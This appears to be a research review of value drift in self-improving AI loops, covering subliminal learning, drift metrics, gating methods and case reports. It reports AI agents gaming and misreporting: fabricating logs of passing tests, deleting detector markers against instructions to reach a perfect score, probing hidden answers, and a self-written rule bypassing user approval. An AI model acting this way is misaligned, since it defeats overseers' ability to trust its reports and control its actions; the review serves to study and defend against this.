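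In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment. They told the teacher to love a certain animal, actor or politician, had it continue 30,000 number sequences, removed any output with the wrong format, and trained the student on 10,000 of the rest. They trained a control student on sequences from a teacher without that instruction. When asked about its favourite politician, one Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

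They also trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's sequences from the control's. It found almost nothing in the data, with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though a better classifier might find more. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used stricter filters, removing references to the trait with both fixed rules and GPT-4.1. Animal preferences still passed through in every task they tested, including code, news summaries and lists of minerals, though not for every animal in every task.

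However, the effect was almost absent in Ministral 8B, one of the three models van der Weijden and colleagues tested. Its strength also varied widely across the 30 traits tested in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank sets how complex a change it can make. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the student's instructions differed between training and testing. One student named wolves in 50% of answers with the training instructions, but in 13% with no instructions.

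These findings are compatible with those of Egan and colleagues, who used one model and a rank of 8 throughout. A loop that updates its model with small add-ons and keeps the same system prompt is therefore more exposed to transfer than one that retrains the whole model. A model that trains on its own outputs, or on those of its previous version, already meets one condition for transfer, because it shares its starting weights with the teacher.

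Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain the safety losses under Absolute Zero, though. It moves a student towards its teacher, and in self-training the model is its own teacher. It could preserve a trait that entered in an earlier round, but it doesn't explain why a safe model would become less safe. Erosion of earlier safety training is a better explanation.

### Scoring data by its predicted effect

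Persona vectors can be used to check data for effects that a reader would miss. A model's internal activity while it answers is a long list of numbers. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to suppress it. They took the average difference in activity as the direction for that trait. Adding activity along this direction brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses it (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026).

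To score a training example with prompt x and answer y, the method also has the untrained model write its own answer y′ to the same prompt. The score, called the projection difference, is

(a(x, y) − a(x, y′)) · v,

where a is the average activity over an answer and v has length 1. If the training answer measures 3 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 2, and training on many such examples should make the model more sycophantic. Across fine-tuned models, Chen, Arditi and colleagues found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between movement along a trait's direction and how strongly the model showed the trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the data score also flags examples that filters based on language models miss.

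Self-training is a problem for this score. When the current model writes the training answers, y and y′ come from the same source, so the score should average about zero unless the loop keeps an unusual selection of answers. Yet Shao and colleagues found that safety fell in this kind of training. Comparing against the original model's answers would help detect drift from earlier rounds, but not the loss of safety in the first round.

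The method also requires someone to name the trait in advance. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors remain informative across stages of training, which suggests that a loop could reuse them for several rounds. However, it tested only four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A vector for "acts without asking permission" would be more useful against change C than any of these.

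Engineers can also add a trait's persona vector during training to reduce the pressure on the model to learn the trait itself. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this on data designed to teach a trait. Without the vector, training on this data raised the share of answers showing the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Adding the vector only partly prevented the increase. It also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. The models became safer in most runs, but the sycophancy results for a Llama model showed that this effect is unreliable. Each result came from a single run.

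Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weight updates instead, which doesn't require naming it. They fine-tune the same starting model separately on several datasets from one teacher, covering different tasks. Skills should vary from dataset to dataset, while a hidden trait should appear in every update with similar strength. If Δ̄ is the average update and S measures how the updates vary around it, the estimated trait direction is proportional to

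S⁻¹Δ̄.

Put simply, this divides the average strength of each direction by its variance. Suppose a trait has an average strength of 1 and a variance of 0.01, and a skill has an average strength of 5 and a variance of 5. The average update points mostly towards the skill, but after the division the trait has a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of 1.

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the weight update for a tenth. The animal preference disappeared, and the model did the task as well as before. When they pushed the weights far along the direction, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so an engineer could identify the trait without first guessing it.

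The proof assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks, which is true of a love of owls but not of skipping permission requests to finish sooner. The method could therefore fail on change C, where dropping the precaution raises the score. It also returns a direction even when there is no harmful trait, so a person still has to interpret the result.

### Are changes to data riskier than changes to algorithms?

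In 2023, Quintin Pope described the "Supervising AIs improving AIs" research agenda and tentatively argued that AI-made improvements to training data are riskier for values than improvements to training algorithms (architectures, loss functions, optimisers and settings such as the learning rate). He reasoned that behaviour comes mostly from data, while algorithm changes are mostly value-neutral. He also thought that AI systems were closer to automating work on data and that better algorithms were unlikely to disrupt alignment methods.

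The first reason has good support. With the same training settings, insecure code made some models much worse than secure code did. But several experiments kept the data fixed and still got different results:

| Source | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Training settings | Secure or insecure code | DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse out of 10 in two runs with insecure code |
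| Schreiber and Goldstein | Insecure code | Length of training | DeepSeek-V3.1 had no significant loss after 8 steps, but a large one after 40 |
| Nief and colleagues | Number sequences | LoRA rank | Students named wolves in 9% of answers at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512 |
| Shao and colleagues | The model and its weights | Workflow | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

In the two middle experiments, the harmful tendency still came from the data, but the settings determined how strongly the model acquired it. A gate therefore has to consider both. If one reviewer approves a dataset after a short training run and another later approves longer training because it improves the score, the combination can produce a misaligned model that neither tested.

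Schreiber and Goldstein present early stopping as a remedy. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided any significant loss of alignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. In GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment. But finding the stopping point requires a test for the misalignment, and under adversarial prompts one of the early-stopped models did as badly as the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects similar limits for other remedies. For example, three mitigations used in production made misalignment rarer, but certain prompts, some of them harmless, still triggered it, so a gate that doesn't use those prompts would accept the model.

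The reward function is a clearer exception to the idea that algorithms are neutral, since Pope counts loss functions as part of the algorithm. In the Anthropic experiment, the reward function rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and the model then behaved worse well beyond those tasks. One could equally call this a data problem, because the model learned from its own records of cheating. Algorithm and data are hard to separate in training with rewards, because the reward determines which behaviour the model learns from, and that behaviour produces the next round's data.

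Pope's second reason is out of date. Karpathy's agent already edits training code, and doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a network's training run and changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edits its own weights without any training data, so a data filter would have nothing to inspect.

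The third reason remains mostly untested. Pope asked for experiments that combine new algorithms with existing alignment methods. All the experiments on values described here kept the model's architecture fixed, so they can't show whether a new architecture would respond to safety training as well as the old one.

Pope's claim is still a reasonable guide to where to look first, because data has a direct and well-documented effect on values. But it is a poor reason to test algorithm changes less. It is safer to test the trained model whichever part of the process changed, with the workflow, memory and prompts it will have in use.

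## Attempts to measure value drift over many rounds

Testing every finished version of a model helps only if the tests can detect a change in the model's values. Most of the experiments so far tracked one behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. A loop that runs for months needs a broader measure, and several groups have tried to build one.

### What a drift measure must do

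A good measure detects value drift but is unaffected by changes in style and skill, since the loop is usually meant to improve skill. It also shows which update caused a shift, so the team knows what to undo.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances during ordinary training by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, at many points. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. This measure mostly ignores style, because a better-written answer with the same stance gets the same score. When they trained a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. But an opinion on immigration is poor evidence of whether an agent will ask before deleting files, so a research loop would need similar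 questions about conduct.

Attributing a shift to an update is harder, because each stage of training starts from the model that the previous stage produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared five sequences of training methods, using survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. It found that training history matters even among models whose current answers look similar. One attempt to sway Republican-leaning models flipped 2% of answers if the lean dated from the first stage of training, but 10% if the model had been neutral after that stage. The two sets of models may also have differed in how strongly they leaned.

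### Six models that rewrote their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) followed self-changes over more rounds. Six models each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and kept the same weights throughout. In each round, a model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted a draft or declared that it had finished.

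Stroganov used three instructions: create a better version of yourself, create a happier version of yourself, or do whatever you like. Each model ran three times with each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. The usual limit was 20 rounds.

| Model | Runs it ended itself (of 9) | Drafts it rejected | Audit: new prompt better | Audit: old prompt better | Audit: no reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
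| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Whether a model ended its own run depended more on the model than on the instruction, although the instruction also mattered. Models ended 15 of 18 runs when told they could do as they liked, 9 of 18 when told to become happier, and 7 of 18 when told to improve. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds without the model declaring that it was finished.

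The last three columns come from a blind audit of changes that the models had accepted in the improvement runs. For each sampled change, Stroganov took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated new answers under the old and new prompts. The same model, running with the old prompt, chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for the audit.

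None of GPT-4o's 20 sampled changes produced a reliable preference, because the model's choice flipped every time the order of the answers was swapped. A judge choosing at random would do this all 20 times only about once in a million, so GPT-4o probably has a strong position bias, which could hide small differences. The prompts themselves still support Stroganov's conclusion. One accepted "improvement" kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Adaptive" with "Dynamic".

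GPT-5.1's new prompts lost 8 comparisons and won 3. If the old and new prompts were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the changes did harm. Harm is still plausible, because the prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 and the judge often preferred the more concise answers from the older prompt. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, none of the models considered that a difference in its tests might be due to chance.

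The audit measures answer quality, and the test questions limit what it can show about values. In the improvement runs, 78% of GPT-4o's test conversations were routine requests for help, and none involved a crisis or a request that could be read as either harmless or harmful. A prompt that weakened a safeguard could look identical to the previous prompt in these test conversations.

### Why stable value words do not show stable behaviour

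Stroganov also tracked the values that the prompts expressed. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, and no model wrote a prompt that promoted deception or gaining power. The wording was less stable, and in 22 of the 54 runs a later prompt dropped all the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier prompt had contained.

A model may keep a value that its prompt no longer mentions. One Sonnet run cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A keyword count records this as a loss of helpfulness, but the model's trained habit of helping is in its weights, which the experiment did not change.

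Wording that persists in the prompts is also weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-modification, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than other models' answers did. The models may therefore keep writing about honesty because they describe themselves that way by default. A prompt can also keep the words "be honest and careful" while gaining a rule to act without waiting for replies. Stroganov did not compare early and late prompts on any outside test of behaviour.

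In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction explicitly. They put 25 agents in a simulated world with little water and gave each one a fixed description of its original values and an editable description of its current ones. The simulation saved the current description at fixed intervals, regardless of when the agent revised it. Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral rules, 27 of them against self-deception. The researchers point out that such edits do not show a lasting change in values or actions. The prompt asked agents to compare the two descriptions, which may have suggested that they should change something.

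### The Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure outputs instead of self-descriptions. Their Goal Drift Index compares a current answer with a baseline answer from the start of the loop:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × wording + 0.21 × form + 0.29 × distribution.

The meaning part is the distance between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing what each answer is about. The wording part compares how often each word or word fragment appears. The form part compares features such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks. The distribution part compares the embeddings of a batch of recent answers with those of the baseline.

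The researchers set the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using human labels of whether answers had drifted substantially. They report calibrating on 18 tasks for three rounds each, but elsewhere they give the total as six tasks. They then ran Qwen3-8B on 63 tasks from each of three benchmarks for up to 20 rounds.

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
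| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

The truthfulness results suggest that the index is not very sensitive to values. Separate checks found 170 violations for truthfulness, including 91 fabrications, and none for code, yet the average index was only 0.034 higher for truthfulness.

The formula helps explain this. Suppose the invented coding agent normally answers a clean-up request with a short plan that includes asking the owner first. One new version writes the same plan as a long bulleted list. Another keeps the old text but leaves out the sentence about asking. With invented but plausible values for the four parts, the index could look like this:

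| New answer | Meaning | Wording | Form | Distribution | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plan as a long list | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Same text without asking | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The harmless change pushes the index over the threshold, while the harmful one barely moves it. The index also rises when a model replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, so it mixes gains in skill with drift. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents with persistent memory, found a related problem with measuring distance in meaning. Restoring an agent's original prompt while leaving its memories in place could move its answers further from the original ones than the edited prompt alone had.

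Sahoo and colleagues also test only a mild form of self-change. They give the model feedback on its answer and ask for a better one. They call the result an improved model, but the weights stay the same, so the experiment is closer to repeated editing than to retraining.

Some of the paper's numbers conflict. The paper states that 27.5% of tasks converged, meaning that their scores settled, but gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. It reports 91.5% elsewhere, while a figure caption states that 72.5% did not converge. The reported ratio of quality gained to drift for truthfulness is about 0.60, but the averages in the table imply about 0.07. These results are therefore not a good basis for using 0.44 as a safety limit in another loop. Measuring drift from the initial model instead of the previous round is still sound, and doesn't depend on this index.

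### Comparing an evolved agent with an unchanged copy

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measures conduct directly. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks. During the first five tasks, the agent can save changes to its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback on whether it completed the work. The researchers then switch off self-change and run five safety tests.

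An agent may fail a safety test by bad luck or because the task is hard. To separate these causes from self-change, the researchers also gave each test to a paired agent that had never changed itself. They attributed a failure to self-change only if the unchanged agent stayed safe and a reviewing model traced the failure to an earlier update, with a score of at least 4 out of 5.

Across three models, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%) and the unchanged agents failed none. The evolved agents also completed more of these tasks (47.2%) than the unchanged agents did (35.7%).

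The unchanged agent's zero failure rate results from how the researchers chose the tests. They selected initial tasks that this agent completed safely, then rewrote each up to five times, looking for a version on which only the evolved agent failed. This is a reasonable way to find failures, but 43.9% is not an estimate of how often they happen in ordinary use.

The counts for all the task versions tried during the search make a fairer comparison:

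| Outcome over 3,435 task versions | Evolved agent | Unchanged agent |
|---|---|---|
| All safety failures | 1,105 (32.2%) | 833 (24.3%) |
| Failures where the other agent stayed safe | 514 | 242 |

The difference of 8 points is much smaller but still too large to be luck. It may overstate the effect, because the search steered towards tasks that only the evolved agent would fail. In 242 cases only the unchanged agent failed, so one paired run cannot establish the cause of a particular failure. If chance produced as many one-sided failures for each agent, and no update made an agent safer, chance would account for 242 of the 514 cases in which only the evolved agent failed.

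The saved updates show how a useful rule can become harmful. One agent wrote a permanent rule to include full insurance details in all administrative output. It later put the user's bank account number and insurance IDs in a note telling a friend that she might be late for dinner. Some people might not call this a violation, because the test request had asked for those details. A clearer case is an instruction to treat "approval needed" as covered by standard delegated authority, which resembles change C, the deletion of the ask-first rule.

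Many failures occurred after a new "always" rule in the instruction files took priority over a safety statement at the top. Checking only that the safety statement was intact would have missed this problem. Tools had the highest failure rate, at 56%, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One tool, for example, hid sensitive data only if the agent asked it to.

The researchers also looked for drift in the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. The unchanged agent resolved 72% of the risks that came up in its reasoning, while the evolved agent resolved 53%. A monitor based on such signs stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to tools, because the fault may be in the tool's code and leave no trace in the reasoning.

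### Finding the update responsible

*SEABENCH* attributes a failure to the whole series of updates. Das and colleagues acknowledge that attributing it to one update requires a second agent that differs from the first only in that update. Removing updates one at a time fails if two updates each cause the same harm, because removing either leaves the other in place.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, compare single updates before the loop accepts them. In one of their small grid worlds, an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Under four possible updates, the agent reaches the goal in five steps and earns the same reward, but under two of them it disturbs the sushi. A gate that uses only reward and step count can't distinguish between these updates.

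One method searches for an alternative update that scores the same as the proposed one but behaves visibly differently. It runs both updates from the same saved state, and a reviewing model judges whether the proposed update is less safe. If no such alternative exists, the loop keeps its current version.

The researchers followed 464 starting programs through ten rounds:

| Gate | Accepted a harmful update | Less safe at some point | Less safe at the end |
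|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 47.4% | 30.4% | 7.8% |
| Reviewer sees only the proposed update | 19.4% | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| Reviewer compares the two updates | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

Under the original rule, 141 programs became less safe at some point, but only 36 were less safe at the end. Testing only the final versions would have missed the other 105, and an agent can do lasting damage before it recovers.

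These worlds are simple enough for a computer to list every possible update. Applied to a customer-service agent's written memories, the method reduced rule violations only from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations. It also only compares updates with each other, so the safer of two may still be worse than the version the loop already has.

### Comparison with the parent and with the original

Comparing each new version with its parent, the version just before it, can miss a slow decline. Suppose the original coding agent asks before deleting anything in 98% of test cases, and the gate rejects a new version if its share is more than 3 points below its parent's. If each round lowers the share by 2 points, every version passes while the share keeps falling.

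| Round | Asks first | Change from parent | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | – | – |
| 1 | 96% | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 94% | −2 | −4 |
| 5 | 88% | −2 | −10 |
| 10 | 78% | −2 | −20 |
| 20 | 58% | −2 | −40 |

Every version passes the comparison with its parent, but a gate that applied the same 3-point limit to the total change from the original would stop the decline in round 2. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calls this pattern gradual blueprint erosion and recommends auditing the whole line of versions. The survey presents it as a threat rather than a measured result, but refusals did decline gradually in Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments.

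A stricter limit for each round would not fully solve the problem, because tests are noisy. With a 5% false-alarm rate, detecting a fall from 98% to 96% nine times out of ten takes about 1,240 test cases per version. Detecting the 20-point fall by round 10 takes only about 40 per version. The total loss grows each round while the noise stays roughly the same, so occasional comparisons with the original can detect a decline that would take too many test cases to detect between consecutive versions.

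Comparisons across rounds work only if the tests stay the same. Cai and colleagues prove a guarantee for loops whose tasks change over time, but it subtracts each round's shift in the task mix from the gain. If ten updates each guarantee a gain of 3 points but 4% of the task mix changes each round, the combined guarantee allows a loss of 10 points (30 points of gain minus 40 for the shifts). Time limits must also match. In the proof about rising scores and falling quality, the loss appeared only when both versions had the same longer limit.

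Comparing a version with its parent still helps find the cause. If version 16 fails against the original, an engineer can test version 8, then version 4 or 12, and so on, and find the update responsible in four tests, provided that a single update caused the failure and later versions did not recover. If the decline was gradual, the search finds only the version that crossed the limit, and the engineer may have to undo several updates.

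The original is also an imperfect standard. Sahoo and colleagues note that if the original was already misaligned, low drift only shows that the fault is still there. People may also want some behaviour to change, in which case a team has to choose a new reference version. If the team does this after every release, small losses can build up across releases, just as they do between parent and child.

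## Case reports from self-improving and automated research systems

Most of the experiments so far were designed to study harm. Case reports come from systems built for other purposes, such as improving coding agents or training methods, where people happened to find gaming. These reports provide little evidence of how common the problem is, but nobody planted the changes they describe.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

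The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025, replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's original design with tests. It starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a model with fixed weights (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool that runs commands, and a tool that views or overwrites whole files. Everything around the model is Python code that the agent can edit.

In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent. The system tests this child on 10 coding tasks, and on 50 more if the child can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising children go on to 200 tasks.

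A child agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase. Its score only affects how often the system picks it as a parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule requiring a gain in every round would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent. In comparison runs without an archive, where each new agent replaced the last, a bad change made later improvements harder, and the results were worse. A team estimating the harm from a wrong rejection should therefore include the later improvements that the rejected change would have made possible.

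After 80 rounds, success on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. That gain was nearly a third smaller than the gain on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, where success rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. There is no similar check on the SWE-bench gain, because it was measured on tasks that also helped to select the agent.

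Several real edits resembled change A, the better file-editing tool. One agent with a new tool that replaces an exact piece of text scored 40.5%. Another agent's new tool had nearly the same aim but edited by line number or by word, and that agent scored only 23.3%. A reviewer reading the two proposals could hardly have predicted this difference, which is a good reason to run a change before judging it.

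Another successful edit made the agent attempt each task several times and used a second model call to choose the best answer. This edit resembles the workflow that sharply reduced refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, but the coding scores that guided the search would not have shown a drop in refusals.

### What the transfer tests show

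Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents had adapted to the quirks of one model or one benchmark. They changed the model inside the best agent, and separately tried each benchmark's best agent on the other benchmark.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
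| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last gain is equivalent to solving 49 of 200 tasks instead of 40, which could be luck. The other gains are probably too large to be luck. They are also hard to explain as reward hacking, since a trick that exploits one benchmark's scorer should not help on another. Transfer is therefore good evidence that most of the improvement is real.

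Transfer to another model is no evidence that an improvement is safe. The gain from deleting the ask-first rule (change C) would probably transfer too, because an agent that never waits for replies finishes more tasks whichever model it uses. A safeguard may also transfer less well than a tool, as So and colleagues found when they moved a reduced harness to a weaker model.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

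Some of the agents reported tests they had never run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text instead of running it when its context grew very long. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the groups behind the system, describes a made-up log showing that all the unit tests had passed. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its untested code as tested.

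Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix this fault, in a run of 150 rounds with three test tasks per agent. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that invents a tool call may imitate earlier log entries, including their markers, so the detector treated markers in the model's own text as a sign of an invented call. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding invented calls and, if it made none, up to 1 more for using tools in every model call.

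Agent 96 in the archive scored 1.67 legitimately. The edits in its lineage had improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by removing the markers that the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer catch them.

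This is a real case of change B, the corrupted test record, and a gate that ranked agents by score would have selected the cheating agent over the honest one. The researchers had hidden the detection functions because agents gamed them more often when they could see them. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent, so the agent could still edit half of the measurement system. Moving that code into a protected core, as in Ganesan's system, would have blocked this trick.

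The researchers found the removal because the system records every edit in an agent's line of descent. Sakana AI considers this case easy to detect, and a perfect score after two edits is a reason to look closer. But the edit itself looked harmless. A code comment described it as a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers", which a hurried reviewer might approve as tidying up.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

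In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written step reads the test results and produces the instruction for the next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the rules for picking parents and scoring agents stayed fixed.

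The researchers evolved hyperagents on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then had the evolved meta agents work on a new task, improving an agent that grades olympiad mathematics. Starting from an agent that scored 0, the evolved meta agents reached a median gain of 0.62 on a 0-to-1 scale within 50 rounds, while the original meta agent produced no gain. Part of the early gain in such runs comes only from learning to give answers in the required format, but the original meta agent usually failed to achieve even this.

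A change to how a system improves itself can carry over into unrelated work. The evolved meta agents had added a performance tracker and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. A bad lesson, such as a note that a certain shortcut earns high scores, could presumably spread the same way.

The safety findings in *Hyperagents* are mostly observations about the design, without measured rates of harm. The agents ran in isolated containers without general network access, and they could not see the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that hiding those tasks prevents leaks but still allows agents to game the training tasks. They think fixed selection and scoring make the system safer and more stable, but also see these as limits that future versions could remove. They warn that such systems may change faster than people can audit them, in which case a complete log of edits would be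 of little use.

### Automated researchers that gamed their score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied a similar loop to alignment research. They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of training a strong model well with guidance only from a weaker one. The agents improved small Qwen models instead of themselves, but a laboratory could use such methods on the agents' successors.

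The score was the performance gap recovered,

(trained model − weak teacher) / (best possible − weak teacher),

where "best possible" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. With invented numbers, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the best possible is 80%, and the trained model reaches 75%, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison overstates the agents' lead because they could submit as often as they liked and received a score on the test data each time, so part of the 0.97 may be fitted to that data.

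Results on other tasks are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the method tested raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes that method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on chat, so the trial may be weak evidence about the best method.

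The agents gamed the score in four general ways:

- They used patterns in the data that had nothing to do with the teacher. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
- They trained many copies with different random seeds and kept the luckiest.
- They worked out some of the hidden answers by making small changes to a submission and watching the score.
- They found the answers by another route, such as running a piece of code to see whether it worked.

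None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents responded to patches by finding new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues tested methods on data from a different source within the same subject, but this did not expose the tricks based on data patterns, because the patterns held there too. Transfer to a new test is therefore evidence against gaming only if the new test does not share the old one's flaw.

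Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. It recommends evaluations that agents cannot tamper with, together with human inspection of both results and methods.

### The gate in the August 2026 study

A second Anthropic project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gives the fullest description of a working gate of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each of their methods trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU.

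A method went through these steps:

1. The agent writes a short paper on the method, its data and its settings before it has any results. The system freezes the text, so the agent can't adjust the explanation afterwards.
2. A reviewing model reads the code and checks three rules: the training data must not come from the agent or another frontier model, the code must not use benchmark data, and no larger model may generate data.
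3. Another reviewing model compares the code with the paper. It rejects the method if the two differ in substance or if the paper omits a detail needed to repeat the work. Any later edit to the code requires new approval.
4. A separate evaluator runs the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. The agent knows their names but never sees the test items.
5. A capability check rejects the method if the model has become clearly worse at general tasks.
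6. The researchers use a held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods. Only the evaluator's user account can read its data, and the agents' instructions do not name it.
7. The chosen method faces Petri, an audit in which another model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody uses the Petri result to select a method.

Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could no longer uncover hidden answers by making small changes to a submission, as they could in April.

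For each benchmark, the evaluator computes the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and combines these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 53%. This matters because narrow gains are easy to find. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two benchmarks the team had not optimised.

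According to Anthropic's summary, the winning methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures those researchers worked on, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

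### Cheating that the monitor found

After each run, another monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. One model scored how suspicious each part of a transcript was, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged transcripts in full. It confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%.

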